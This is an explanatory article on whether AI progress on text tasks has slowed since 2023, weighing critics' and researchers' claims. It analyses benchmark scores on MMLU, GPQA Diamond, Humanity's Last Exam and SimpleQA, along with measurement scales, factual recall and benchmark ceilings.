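# Has AI progress on text tasks slowed since 2023? Multimodal models and the plateau question

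## What "progress has slowed" means and who says so

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every word fragment that might come next. Software picks one fragment, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, repeating this to build up an answer, an essay or a page of code. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, let people use such a model through a chat window. Since then, the most capable models at any given time, called frontier models, have come mostly from a few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For most of that period, people have argued about whether these models are still improving as fast as they did, usually taking GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as the starting point.

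Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning works best where a machine can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

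In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train them to write out long intermediate reasoning before answering. This uses extra computation each time someone asks a question (inference compute), so developers could now add computing power at inference as well as in training. This matters because much of the argument that progress has slowed is about pretraining alone.

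A multimodal model is a language model that also takes in or produces images, audio or video. GPT-4 already accepted pictures along with text and answered in text, although OpenAI waited about six months before it gave ordinary ChatGPT users the image feature. The later o1-preview came out without image input, so multimodal models did not simply replace text models that had stopped improving. "Text-only" here describes a task whose question and answer are both text, including code and mathematics, whatever else the model answering it can do.

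Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, has 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model writes a fix for each problem, automated tests check whether the fix works, and the score is the share of problems solved.

### Four meanings of "slowed"

The simplest meaning of "progress has slowed" is that models gain fewer points on a test each year. This is easy to calculate but also easy to misread, because scores can't exceed 100%. Suppose scores rise from 50% to 75% in one year and to 87.5% in the next. The yearly gain has halved, from 25 points to 12.5, but in both years the new model made half as many errors as the one before. Whether that counts as slowing depends on whether one cares more about points gained or the share of errors removed.

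"Slowed" can also mean a smaller jump from one model generation (a developer's major numbered release) to the next. OpenAI took a similar time to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (about 33 months) and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (about 29 months), but in the second interval it also released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3. Anyone who had been using o3 in July 2025 compared GPT-5 with o3, not with the GPT-4 of 2023. Spreading the same improvement over more releases makes each jump smaller without reducing the total.

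Progress can also be measured as the gain per unit of training compute. Suppose every quadrupling of compute raises a model one step on some scale of difficulty, and the developer's budget quadruples every year. The model then climbs one step a year, but each step costs four times as much as the one before. An engineer looking at the bill can correctly report steeply diminishing returns while a customer looking at the product correctly reports constant progress. That progress stays constant only as long as the budget keeps growing at that rate. Researchers expected returns of roughly this shape from the start, based on formulas called scaling laws.

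Training compute seems to have grown so far. The research chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts reported parameter counts near one trillion for three years, while independent estimates of training compute have kept rising. Frontier developers no longer publish parameter counts, so the flat figures don't show whether their models have stopped growing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withhold dataset sizes and training durations for several of their most resource-intensive systems, which makes gain per unit of compute the hardest of the four meanings to check from outside.

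Last, "slowed" can mean that users notice less difference, which depends on what they ask for. GPT-4 could already write a decent polite email in 2023, so someone who only wants emails won't notice later progress in competition mathematics. A programmer who delegates an afternoon's work may notice a change that moved an exam score by only two points. Users also react to tone, speed, price and the product's default model, none of which is quite the same as ability.

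None of these meanings implies another. Yearly gains on an old test can shrink while programmers notice more change than ever. Gain per unit of compute can fall for a decade without progress slowing in any year. A new generation of models can disappoint people because the smaller releases before it already contained most of the improvement.

### The claim that progress slowed

The claim that AI progress has slowed predates GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field's reliance on neural networks, published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. GPT-4 improved on its predecessors by a wide margin, which weakened the claim, but Marcus's complaint was mainly about reliability and reasoning, and he did not think GPT-4 had resolved it.

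The claim that progress had slowed came back in November 2024 with better sourcing. OpenAI employees who had tested the company's next large model, called Orion internally, told the technology news site The Information that it was better than earlier models, but that the improvement was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Some OpenAI researchers thought it was not reliably better at certain tasks, such as coding. Bloomberg reported within days that Google and Anthropic had run into similar disappointments. The sources were anonymous and the model was unfinished, but people inside OpenAI were describing a smaller improvement from a very large training effort. OpenAI's later conduct fits their account, since it released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and kept the name GPT-5 for something else.

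The employees described a smaller jump per generation and less gain from pretraining, not a general halt. The same article in The Information reported that OpenAI was putting effort into reasoning models instead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the coverage with a one-line post: "there is no wall".

People most often associate the slowdown with Ilya Sutskever, but his claim was narrower than the ones others have used it to support. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist and had done as much as anyone to promote training ever larger models. In November 2024 he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later, at NeurIPS, the field's main research conference, he said that pretraining as the field knew it would end because data was limited. He argued that computing power keeps growing as chips and data centres improve, but there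 is only one internet, whose text he compared to a fossil fuel, and developers had already used most of what was worth using.

Text written by models could in principle make up for a shortage of human text, but Stanford HAI finds in its 2026 research chapter that such synthetic data is still not replacing real data in pretraining, so this part of Sutskever's argument still holds. He did not conclude, however, that models would stop improving across the board. He named synthetic data, inference compute and agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) as possible ways forward, and he told the same audience that he expected superintelligence eventually.

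Within days of GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025, Marcus published a critique whose title called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. He pointed to familiar errors, such as illegal chess moves, and argued that models of this type still fail when a problem differs enough from their training data. His criticism concerns the kind of progress as well as its pace, so even large gains on every benchmark would not necessarily answer his objection about unfamiliar problems.

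Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made the more careful argument about pace in a *New Yorker* article of the same month titled *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He argued that pretraining had produced the large gains up to GPT-4 but faltered with Orion, and that the companies then turned to post-training and presented its results as a continuation of the same curve. He compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to tuning one, which can make the car much more useful but does not turn a family saloon into a racing car. His position is testable because it implies that improvement after 2024 should be real but patchy and modest. It also assumes that post-training can add only limited gains, and in August 2025 nobody had found where that limit was.

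### The claim that progress moved elsewhere

Many people assume that progress on text is more or less finished and that the remaining gains lie in images, audio, video and product features, but few say so outright. Lux Research's *What's Next for AI in 2026* (2026), a webinar from a technology consultancy, comes about as close as any. The subtitle is "From LLM Limits to Image Models". In the announcement, the firm takes it as given that "model performance plateaus" and describes development as moving from large language models to miniature models and world models, which predict how a scene or environment changes. The announcement is marketing copy for clients who worry about the return on data centres, and it includes no measurements to support the word "plateaus".

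Better-known people hold related views. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that text carries too little information about the physical world for a model trained on it to reach human-level intelligence, and that researchers should train systems on video and other sensory data. His claim is about how far language models can ultimately go, so someone could accept it and still expect them to get better at contracts and code for years. Altman said in October 2024 that agents would be the next thing to feel like a giant breakthrough, and that the models themselves would keep improving.

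Stanford HAI writes in the technical chapter of its *AI Index Report 2026* that the leading models have drawn level with each other, so capability no longer clearly separates them and competition is shifting towards cost, reliability and usefulness in practice. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, puts the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one as of March 2026. The gap between rival models doesn't show how much any of them has improved since last year, so this convergence is not in itself evidence that progress has slowed.

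This view combines two claims, that gains on text have stopped and that gains elsewhere have grown. Impressive video generators are evidence only for the second. The weaknesses Lynch lists span text and other media. Frontier models did poorly at learning from video, generating coherent video and telling the time, but also at multi-step planning, financial analysis and some expert-level academic exams, which mostly involve text.

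### The claim that progress sped up

Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, disagrees with Newport. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it reports that the best score rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The first takeaway of Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* is blunter: "AI capability is not plateauing. It is accelerating and reaching more people than ever."

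As evidence, the institute reports that several frontier models now match or exceed human baselines on doctoral-level science questions, competition mathematics and reasoning that involves images. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a single year. Lynch adds that on Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out jobs by typing commands into a computer, success rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3% by the spring of 2026. On cybersecurity problems, agents' success rate rose from 15% in 2024 to 93%. Typed commands and software fixes are text, so at least part of this improvement was on text tasks, which does not fit the view that progress has "moved elsewhere".

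These figures are hard to square with "not much better than this". They are weaker support for "accelerating", because showing acceleration requires an earlier and a later rate, and each figure gives the change over only one interval. Epoch's comparison of the periods before and after April 2024 is at least the right kind of evidence. The takeaway also conflates capability with reach. AI could have stopped improving altogether and still have been adopted by 88% of organisations and used by four in five university students. Stanford HAI acknowledges growing doubts about the benchmarks' reliability in its technical chapter, and OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

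The technologist Ramez Naam raises a different objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares forecasts of AI capability with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI at work. Many of the forecasts build on the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes 50% of the time. A stricter version uses an 80% success rate. Naam finds that, at the 80% level, the length of the tasks OpenAI's systems handle in real research grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts, and that the gap is widening. His explanation is that benchmark builders need tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier.

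Naam calls the capabilities impressive but complains that progress is slower than forecast. That is not a claim that progress has slowed since 2023, because it could have sped up by less than forecasters expected.

### What the AI100 panel concluded

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a programme that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed and Stanford accepted in 2014. Every five years it recruits a panel of researchers to answer the same questions about the field. The third panel, twelve people led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, published *AI Goes Mainstream* in November 2026.

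The Next Web covered it the same day, in an article by Constantin (2026), *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. The panel's twelve takeaways, which Smith (2026) lists in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, do not put it in the "slowed" camp, though the headline alone would. The panel writes that scaling, meaning building systems with ever more compute and data, is running into limits on both, and that this is "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute". In its last takeaway, it calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and adds that if the pace holds, the next five should surprise people just as much.

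The body of Constantin's article is more accurate than its headline. She reports that new high-quality data is running short, that compute for frontier models costs too much, and that the panel thinks further progress will come from better algorithms, smaller models, and longer reasoning. She also quotes the panel's remark that AI "is not yet paying its way", but this concerns company returns and national statistics, and a technology can improve quickly while losing money.

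The panel agrees with Sutskever about pretraining but not with Newport about what follows from it. It has some reason to be cautious about declaring limits. According to Stanford HAI's description of a seminar on *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), Wooldridge was to revisit the 2021 panel's predictions and ask why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go with the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

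Even so, the panel's word "unprecedented" doesn't show whether progress has slowed since 2023. It covers the five years from 2021, which include ChatGPT and GPT-4 as well as later models. The word would fit either rapid progress up to March 2023 followed by slower progress, or progress that kept accelerating.

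## Scores on text benchmarks from one model generation to the next

The AI100 panel judged five years as a whole, but successive models' scores on the same exam can show whether the pace of progress changed after GPT-4, as long as the exam is neither too easy nor too hard for those models. People debating this question often cite MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. All four use short questions with known answers, so they don't test essays, long projects or conversation.

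### What the exams ask

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), from 2020, has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, nutrition, religion and university physics. A typical question describes a patient's symptoms and offers four diagnoses. Someone who guesses every time gets about 25%. MMLU-Pro, from 2024, has about 12,000 harder questions with up to ten options. The extra options cut the score from guessing to about 10%, and the harder questions require more reasoning.

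GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is narrower and harder. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions, which are designed so that a web search won't answer them. A typical chemistry question gives a starting compound and a series of reagents and asks which of four products results. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% right after spending more than half an hour per question with full web access, while people who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the right field got 65%. GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The 65% score is for the full set, though people often quote it as the human score on Diamond.

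The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025 because models were already scoring over 90% on exams like MMLU, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed its 2,500 questions, one of which asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. According to Scale AI, 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. Some 14% require a diagram or figure, so about 86% are text-only.

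The organisers tried candidate questions on the leading models of the time and kept those the models failed. The first scores were therefore bound to be very low, and later gains somewhat overstate how much models improved.

### The scores

Most people count generations by OpenAI's numbering, so the table below follows OpenAI's main models. The two oldest MMLU scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and those for GPT-4o and o1 come from OpenAI's announcements of these models. Epoch AI ran the GPQA Diamond tests for every model up to GPT-5. The scores for the newest model come from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam measured its three older scores, which are rounded here.

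| Model | Date of the version in the GPQA column | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2023 | 70.0% | 28% | – |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 86.4% | 31% | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 88.7% | 49% | 3%, no tools |
| o1 | December 2024 | 92.3% | 76–77% | 8%, no tools |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | – | 85% | 25%, no tools |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 96.0% | 57.2%, with tools |

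The MMLU column combines scores from two testing procedures. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI put five solved examples before each question, and it tested a version of GPT-4 that had only been pretrained. GPT-4o and o1 got no examples but could write out their reasoning before answering. The change in procedure alone could explain a two-point difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The column also ends early because developers lost interest in the exam, which does not appear in OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra.

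GPT-4's starting score on GPQA Diamond is also uncertain. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports 39% at the time of the benchmark's release, eight points more than Epoch AI measured. Prompts and marking rules differ between evaluators, and Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, even if the model picked the right option. That rule lowers the scores of older and smaller models most. Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored 13–15% in Epoch AI's runs, well below what guessing would earn. Some of the later gain may therefore come from models learning to follow formatting instructions.

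Single runs can also go wrong. In the same data, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% in its March 2025 version, 67% in its May version and 85% in its June version. The model is unlikely to have become that much worse at science and then recovered within a month, so the low May score was probably due mostly to a problem with the run.

The top scores are more reliable. OpenAI's 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra is the maximum over several reasoning settings, which can only raise the score. But on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, an independent test, the same model scored 96.3% in one setting and 96.1% in another, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3%. LLM Reference, a site that copies Epoch AI's results, lists an October 2026 run in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 96.4%. Epoch AI has also compared developers' own GPQA scores from 2023 to 2025 with its measurements and found that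 most agreed closely, which is evidence that companies didn't make up their scores.

Less evidence is available for MMLU-Pro. Its creators measured 72.6% for GPT-4o in 2024. Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on a benchmark-tracking site, lists the top models at about 91% on MMLU-Pro, but it also lists the best GPQA Diamond score as about 85%, a figure that has been out of date since 2025. If both MMLU-Pro scores are accurate, the top models make about a third as many errors as GPT-4o did.

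Humanity's Last Exam still separates the leading models. On its text-only part, the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 61.4% in September 2026. On the full exam, with tools such as web search, OpenAI's launch page lists a score of 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026 the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up subset of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. Because HLE-Diamond uses a different selection of questions, the difference between 65.0% and 80.2% does not measure how much Claude improved.

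The organisers discarded questions that models could answer, but that can't explain most of this rise. Discarding them lowered the scores of the models used as a filter, yet GPT-5, released well after the exam, still got only about a quarter of the questions right.

### How the choice of scale changes the verdict

MMLU scores seem to show a clear slowdown. The score rose 16.4 points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, from 70.0% to 86.4%. OpenAI later reported about 92% for o1, a gain of about 5.5 points, or roughly a third as much.

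Progress can also be measured by the share of errors each new model eliminates. GPT-3.5 got 30% of questions wrong and GPT-4 got 13.6% wrong, so GPT-4 eliminated 55% of the errors. A model that scores 92% gets 8% wrong, which eliminates 41% of GPT-4's errors. The later improvement is still smaller by this measure, but the difference is much less than the roughly threefold gap in percentage points gained.

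Log-odds lead to an intermediate verdict. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm:

log-odds = ln(share right ÷ share wrong)

A model that scores 70.0% gets 2.33 answers right for each one it gets wrong. That ratio rises to 6.35 at 86.4% and 11.5 at 92%. The first gain multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.72, which adds 1.00 to the log-odds, and the second multiplies them by 1.81, which adds 0.59. The second gain is therefore 34% as large as the first in percentage points, 59% as large in log-odds and 75% as large in the share of errors removed.

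Log-odds suit comparisons of scores over a long stretch of progress, though no scale is right for every purpose. On most exams the last few questions are harder than the ones in the middle, and they count for more on a log-odds scale.

On GPQA Diamond the choice matters more. The next table uses the scores above, with 76% for o1.

| Step on GPQA Diamond | Months between versions | Points gained | Errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
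|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | – | 3 | 4% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 11 | 18 | 26% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 7 | 27 | 53% | 1.19 |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 8 | 9 | 38% | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 11 | 73% | 1.44 |

Models gained about 25 points a year on this exam from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but only about 10 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. In log-odds, the yearly gain was about 1.2 before GPT-5 and 1.3 after it. The same results can therefore support a claim that progress has slowed by more than half or that it has not slowed, depending on the scale used.

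The evidence that progress kept its pace after GPT-5 rests on a couple of dozen GPQA Diamond questions, and a few faulty answer keys would distort it. A score of 96% on the 198-question exam means about eight wrong answers. Correcting three of them would raise a model's log-odds by about 0.5, almost as much as the whole step from o1 to GPT-5. Three more right answers would add only 0.06 for a model that gets half the exam right. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page is now archived. The company stopped testing new models on the exam because the top scores had bunched together, with the best at 95.45% on 1 September 2026.

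Exams also distinguish poorly between models that score near chance. GPT-4's three-point lead over GPT-3.5 on GPQA Diamond comes to six questions, and both models scored barely above chance. Someone who looked only at this exam would conclude that GPT-4 hardly improved on GPT-3.5 and that o1 was the real breakthrough, while someone who looked only at MMLU would conclude the reverse. Each exam best distinguishes between models for which it is moderately difficult, and none of these exams is moderately difficult for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

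GPT-4 scored much higher than GPT-3.5 on some exams and no higher on others. OpenAI estimated that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, against the 10th for GPT-3.5, and its score on a chemistry olympiad paper was 36 out of 60, up from 24. Both models got 4 out of 6 on the writing part of the GRE, an exam for admission to American graduate schools, and 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement English Language exam. OpenAI put both below the 5th percentile in competitive programming. Uneven gains after 2024 are therefore hard to use as evidence for Newport's account, since the celebrated advance of 2023 was also uneven.

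### Comparing the jump to GPT-4 with the jump to GPT-5

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Alex Wilkins wrote in *New Scientist* that on many benchmarks it had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reports his examples. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, while GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%.

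Both comparisons are accurate, and neither could have had a different result. GPT-4 had gained 42 points on MMLU, which left fewer than 14 for any successor to gain. On HumanEval, GPT-5 eliminated 80% of the errors GPT-4 still made, a larger share than GPT-4 had eliminated of GPT-3's errors. Wilkins conceded to Obsolete that models released years apart are hard to compare because many of the old tests are no longer used.

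In 2025, Epoch AI tried to get round the problem by using different benchmarks for the two jumps. For each jump, it looked for benchmarks that were widely cited in the field at the time and that the earlier model had struggled with, then subtracted the earlier model's score from the later one's. The benchmarks for the jump to GPT-5 included GPQA Diamond and two sets of competition mathematics problems. Epoch AI found dramatic improvements for both jumps.

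This answers Wilkins's point, but it is weaker than it looks. Unless progress had stopped, the newer model was almost certain to show a big gain on exams that the old model failed and that the field then spent two years working on. Epoch AI calls its approach naive and says that such comparisons are difficult and subjective. It also had no results for the original GPT-4 on the three newer exams. It used the June 2023 version for GPQA Diamond and GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, already a stronger model, for one set of mathematics problems. These substitutions make the jump to GPT-5 look smaller than it was.

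A measure without a ceiling would avoid most of these problems, and METR's time horizon comes closer to being one. Epoch AI reports that the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Obsolete gives the underlying values as roughly nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours seventeen minutes for GPT-5, and interprets them as a sign of a relative slowdown.

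But a 36-fold increase over about 33 months means a doubling every 6.4 months, and a 25-fold increase over 29 months means a doubling every 6.2 months, so the pace was about the same on these figures. METR has since remeasured older models on a larger set of tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lists 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which is about 61 times as long. A correction in March 2026 lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, which could reduce the ratio to about 49. Both ratios are higher than the earlier 36-fold increase, but that increase was measured on the older set of tasks.

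GPT-5 still felt like a let-down, mostly because of the releases in between. Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond scores show how much of the gain had already arrived:

- June 2023: GPT-4, 31%
- November 2023: GPT-4 Turbo, 42%
- April 2024: an updated GPT-4 Turbo, 47%
- May 2024: GPT-4o, 49%
- December 2024: o1, 76–77%
- April 2025: o3, 82%
- August 2025: GPT-5, 85%

GPT-5 scored 54 points higher than GPT-4 and three points higher than o3, which paying customers had been using for four months. The largest step in the list was to o1, which OpenAI did not present as a new numbered generation. Obsolete suggests that OpenAI could have called the model it announced in December 2024 (later released as o3) GPT-5, and that it would have seemed more worthy of the name.

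Competition made the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look even smaller. GPT-4 had no close rival in March 2023, but by the time GPT-5 came out, Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 85% and xAI's Grok 4 had scored 87% on the same exam. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, correctly judged OpenAI's new model to be in basically the same range as those two. That judgment compares the companies with each other, not with where they were in 2023.

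GPT-4 also benefited from an unusually weak baseline. ChatGPT had launched with GPT-3.5, which, according to Obsolete, used technology nearly a year old, so moving to GPT-4 advanced users by more than one step. Developers now release models soon after they finish training. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November 2026, less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

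### Recall without search

The exams discussed so far test both recall of facts and the ability to apply rules. The hummingbird question requires recalling a fact of anatomy, while predicting the product of a chemical reaction requires recalling some rules and applying them correctly several times. A model can improve a lot at applying rules while recalling hardly more than before.

Evaluators can test a model's memory alone by switching off web search and asking for facts that can't be deduced. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions on subjects from history to television, each with a single answer. GPT-4o and the Claude model of the time both got less than half right. Some of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong and it had too many questions on certain topics, so *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) introduced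 a corrected subset of 1,000 questions.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a harder test that Artificial Analysis built for professional use. It has 6,000 questions in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) gives an example, which asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a certain phrase into a debate about perception and knowledge. The instructions tell the model to admit when it doesn't know. A right answer adds to its score, a wrong one subtracts the same amount, and admitting ignorance leaves it unchanged. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones gets zero.

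A model can fail a factual recall question because the fact was missing from its training data or because the model didn't retain it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a recall test that mostly rules out the first explanation, since Wikipedia contains every answer and developers almost always train on Wikipedia. Models still get some of these questions wrong, which suggests a limit on what they retain.

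### Why recall may depend on size

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 how much information a language model can store per parameter. They generated biographies of invented people, trained small models on them and tested how many of the details each model could reproduce. Because they had invented the data, they knew exactly how much information it contained. Models of many sizes stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

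A date of birth within a 200-year span is one of 73,000 possibilities, so storing it takes about 16 bits, or the capacity of eight parameters at 2 bits per parameter. A model with seven billion parameters could hold at most 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimated to be more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

The estimate of 2 bits per parameter comes from models that saw each fact about a thousand times in training. With a hundred exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. The internet mentions Paul Redding's phrase far less often than that, and a real model also uses parameters for grammar, code and much else. If real models stored 2 bits of facts per parameter, even fairly small ones would ace SimpleQA. The estimate is best read as an upper bound for favourable conditions, but it still implies that a bigger model can store more.

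*Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) compared 31 models from ten families on facts from 20 domains, and the larger models beat the smaller ones in every family. Models with only pretraining also recalled more than versions of the same models further trained to follow instructions. Both findings are a problem for a developer that keeps a model's size constant and concentrates on post-training, which should improve reasoning much more than factual recall.

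### Has recall improved more slowly than reasoning?

OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 releases are a good test because the company put out different kinds of models within a few months. OpenAI measured the SimpleQA scores below without search and reported them in its GPT-4.5 announcement and GPT-5 system card. The GPQA Diamond scores are from Epoch AI.

| Model | Kind | SimpleQA | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
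| GPT-4o | general model, no long reasoning | 38.2% | 49% |
| o1 | reasoning model | 47% | 76–77% |
| o3-mini | small reasoning model | 15% | 74–77% |
| GPT-4.5 | very large model, no long reasoning | 62.5% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | reasoning model | about 55% | 85% |

OpenAI's o3-mini did as well as o1 on graduate-level science and reasoned much better than GPT-4o, but it was far worse than GPT-4o at recalling facts. GPT-4.5 had the best factual recall in the table but weaker reasoning than the smaller o3-mini.

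From GPT-4o to GPT-5, accuracy on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, rose by about 17 points, or 0.68 in log-odds. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, which tests scientific reasoning, rose by 36 points, or 1.77 in log-odds. Recall improved more slowly on both scales, and GPT-5 scored lower on SimpleQA than GPT-4.5, which was released six months earlier. We would expect this pattern if recall depends mostly on model size and reasoning mostly on post-training, though OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models. Long reasoning does seem to help a little with recall, since o1 beat GPT-4o by nine points on SimpleQA. Longer reasoning can help a model choose between several uncertain answers, but it can't produce a date that the model never stored.

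The reasoning models took the lead on more than one exam. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its combined index since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without long reasoning.

Google's models don't fit the pattern, however. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google reported a score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a gain of 0.77 in log-odds. In the same launch table, GPQA Diamond rose from 86.4% to 91.9%, a gain of 0.58. Recall improved more than reasoning between these two models, so recall had not hit a general limit in 2024.

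Google's table also shows a wide gap between companies in factual recall. It lists OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 34.9% on SimpleQA Verified and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 29.3%, although both scored over 80% on GPQA Diamond. In late 2025 the best models had similar scores in science reasoning but were more than 40 points apart in recall, so a model's developer was a better guide to its recall than its release date was.

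AA-Omniscience shows a similar pattern with harsher marking. At its release in November 2025, the best score was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro then scored 13. It answered 53% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for the next model, which Artificial Analysis took as a sign that Gemini 3 Pro was very large. But when it didn't give the correct answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer, which kept its score low. A developer can raise this score by training a model to decline questions it would get wrong, without adding to its knowledge, so the share of correct answers is the better measure of recall.

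Published scores for the flagship models of late 2026 say more about reasoning than about factual recall. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra give its GPQA Diamond score to a tenth of a point but have no separate line for SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified or AA-Omniscience. GPT-6 Astra gained 11 points over GPT-5 in science reasoning, but the tables have no comparable figure for recall. Its results on Humanity's Last Exam can't fill the gap, because OpenAI let the model use tools, so it could look up facts instead of remembering them.

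## How benchmark ceilings can look like a plateau

MMLU scores rose quickly up to GPT-4 and slowly after it, but they would have done so even if models had kept improving at a constant rate. Exam designers often use the Rasch model to describe how ability turns into a score. In this model, the log-odds of a right answer equal the test taker's ability minus the question's difficulty, both measured on one scale, so someone whose ability matches the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly.

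Suppose a series of models starts four units below the difficulty of a test's questions and gains one unit of ability a year. The yearly scores would be about 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Progress seems to accelerate for four years, as yearly gains grow from 3 points to 23, and then to stall over the next four, as gains shrink back to 3, even though ability rises at the same rate throughout. A real test mixes easy and hard questions, which spreads the curve over more years, but the curve still flattens at both ends.

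### Faulty questions lower the ceiling

A benchmark's real ceiling is usually below 100% because some questions are faulty. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked as an error.

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each of the 57 subjects. The experts judged whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key named that option. They found faults in more than 9% of the sample. After adjusting for the number of questions in each subject, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error.

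Many of the faults came from copying questions out of textbooks and old exams. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. Cutting five options down to four may sometimes have removed the correct answer. In a formal logic question, the answer key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C wrong, although the brackets make no difference.

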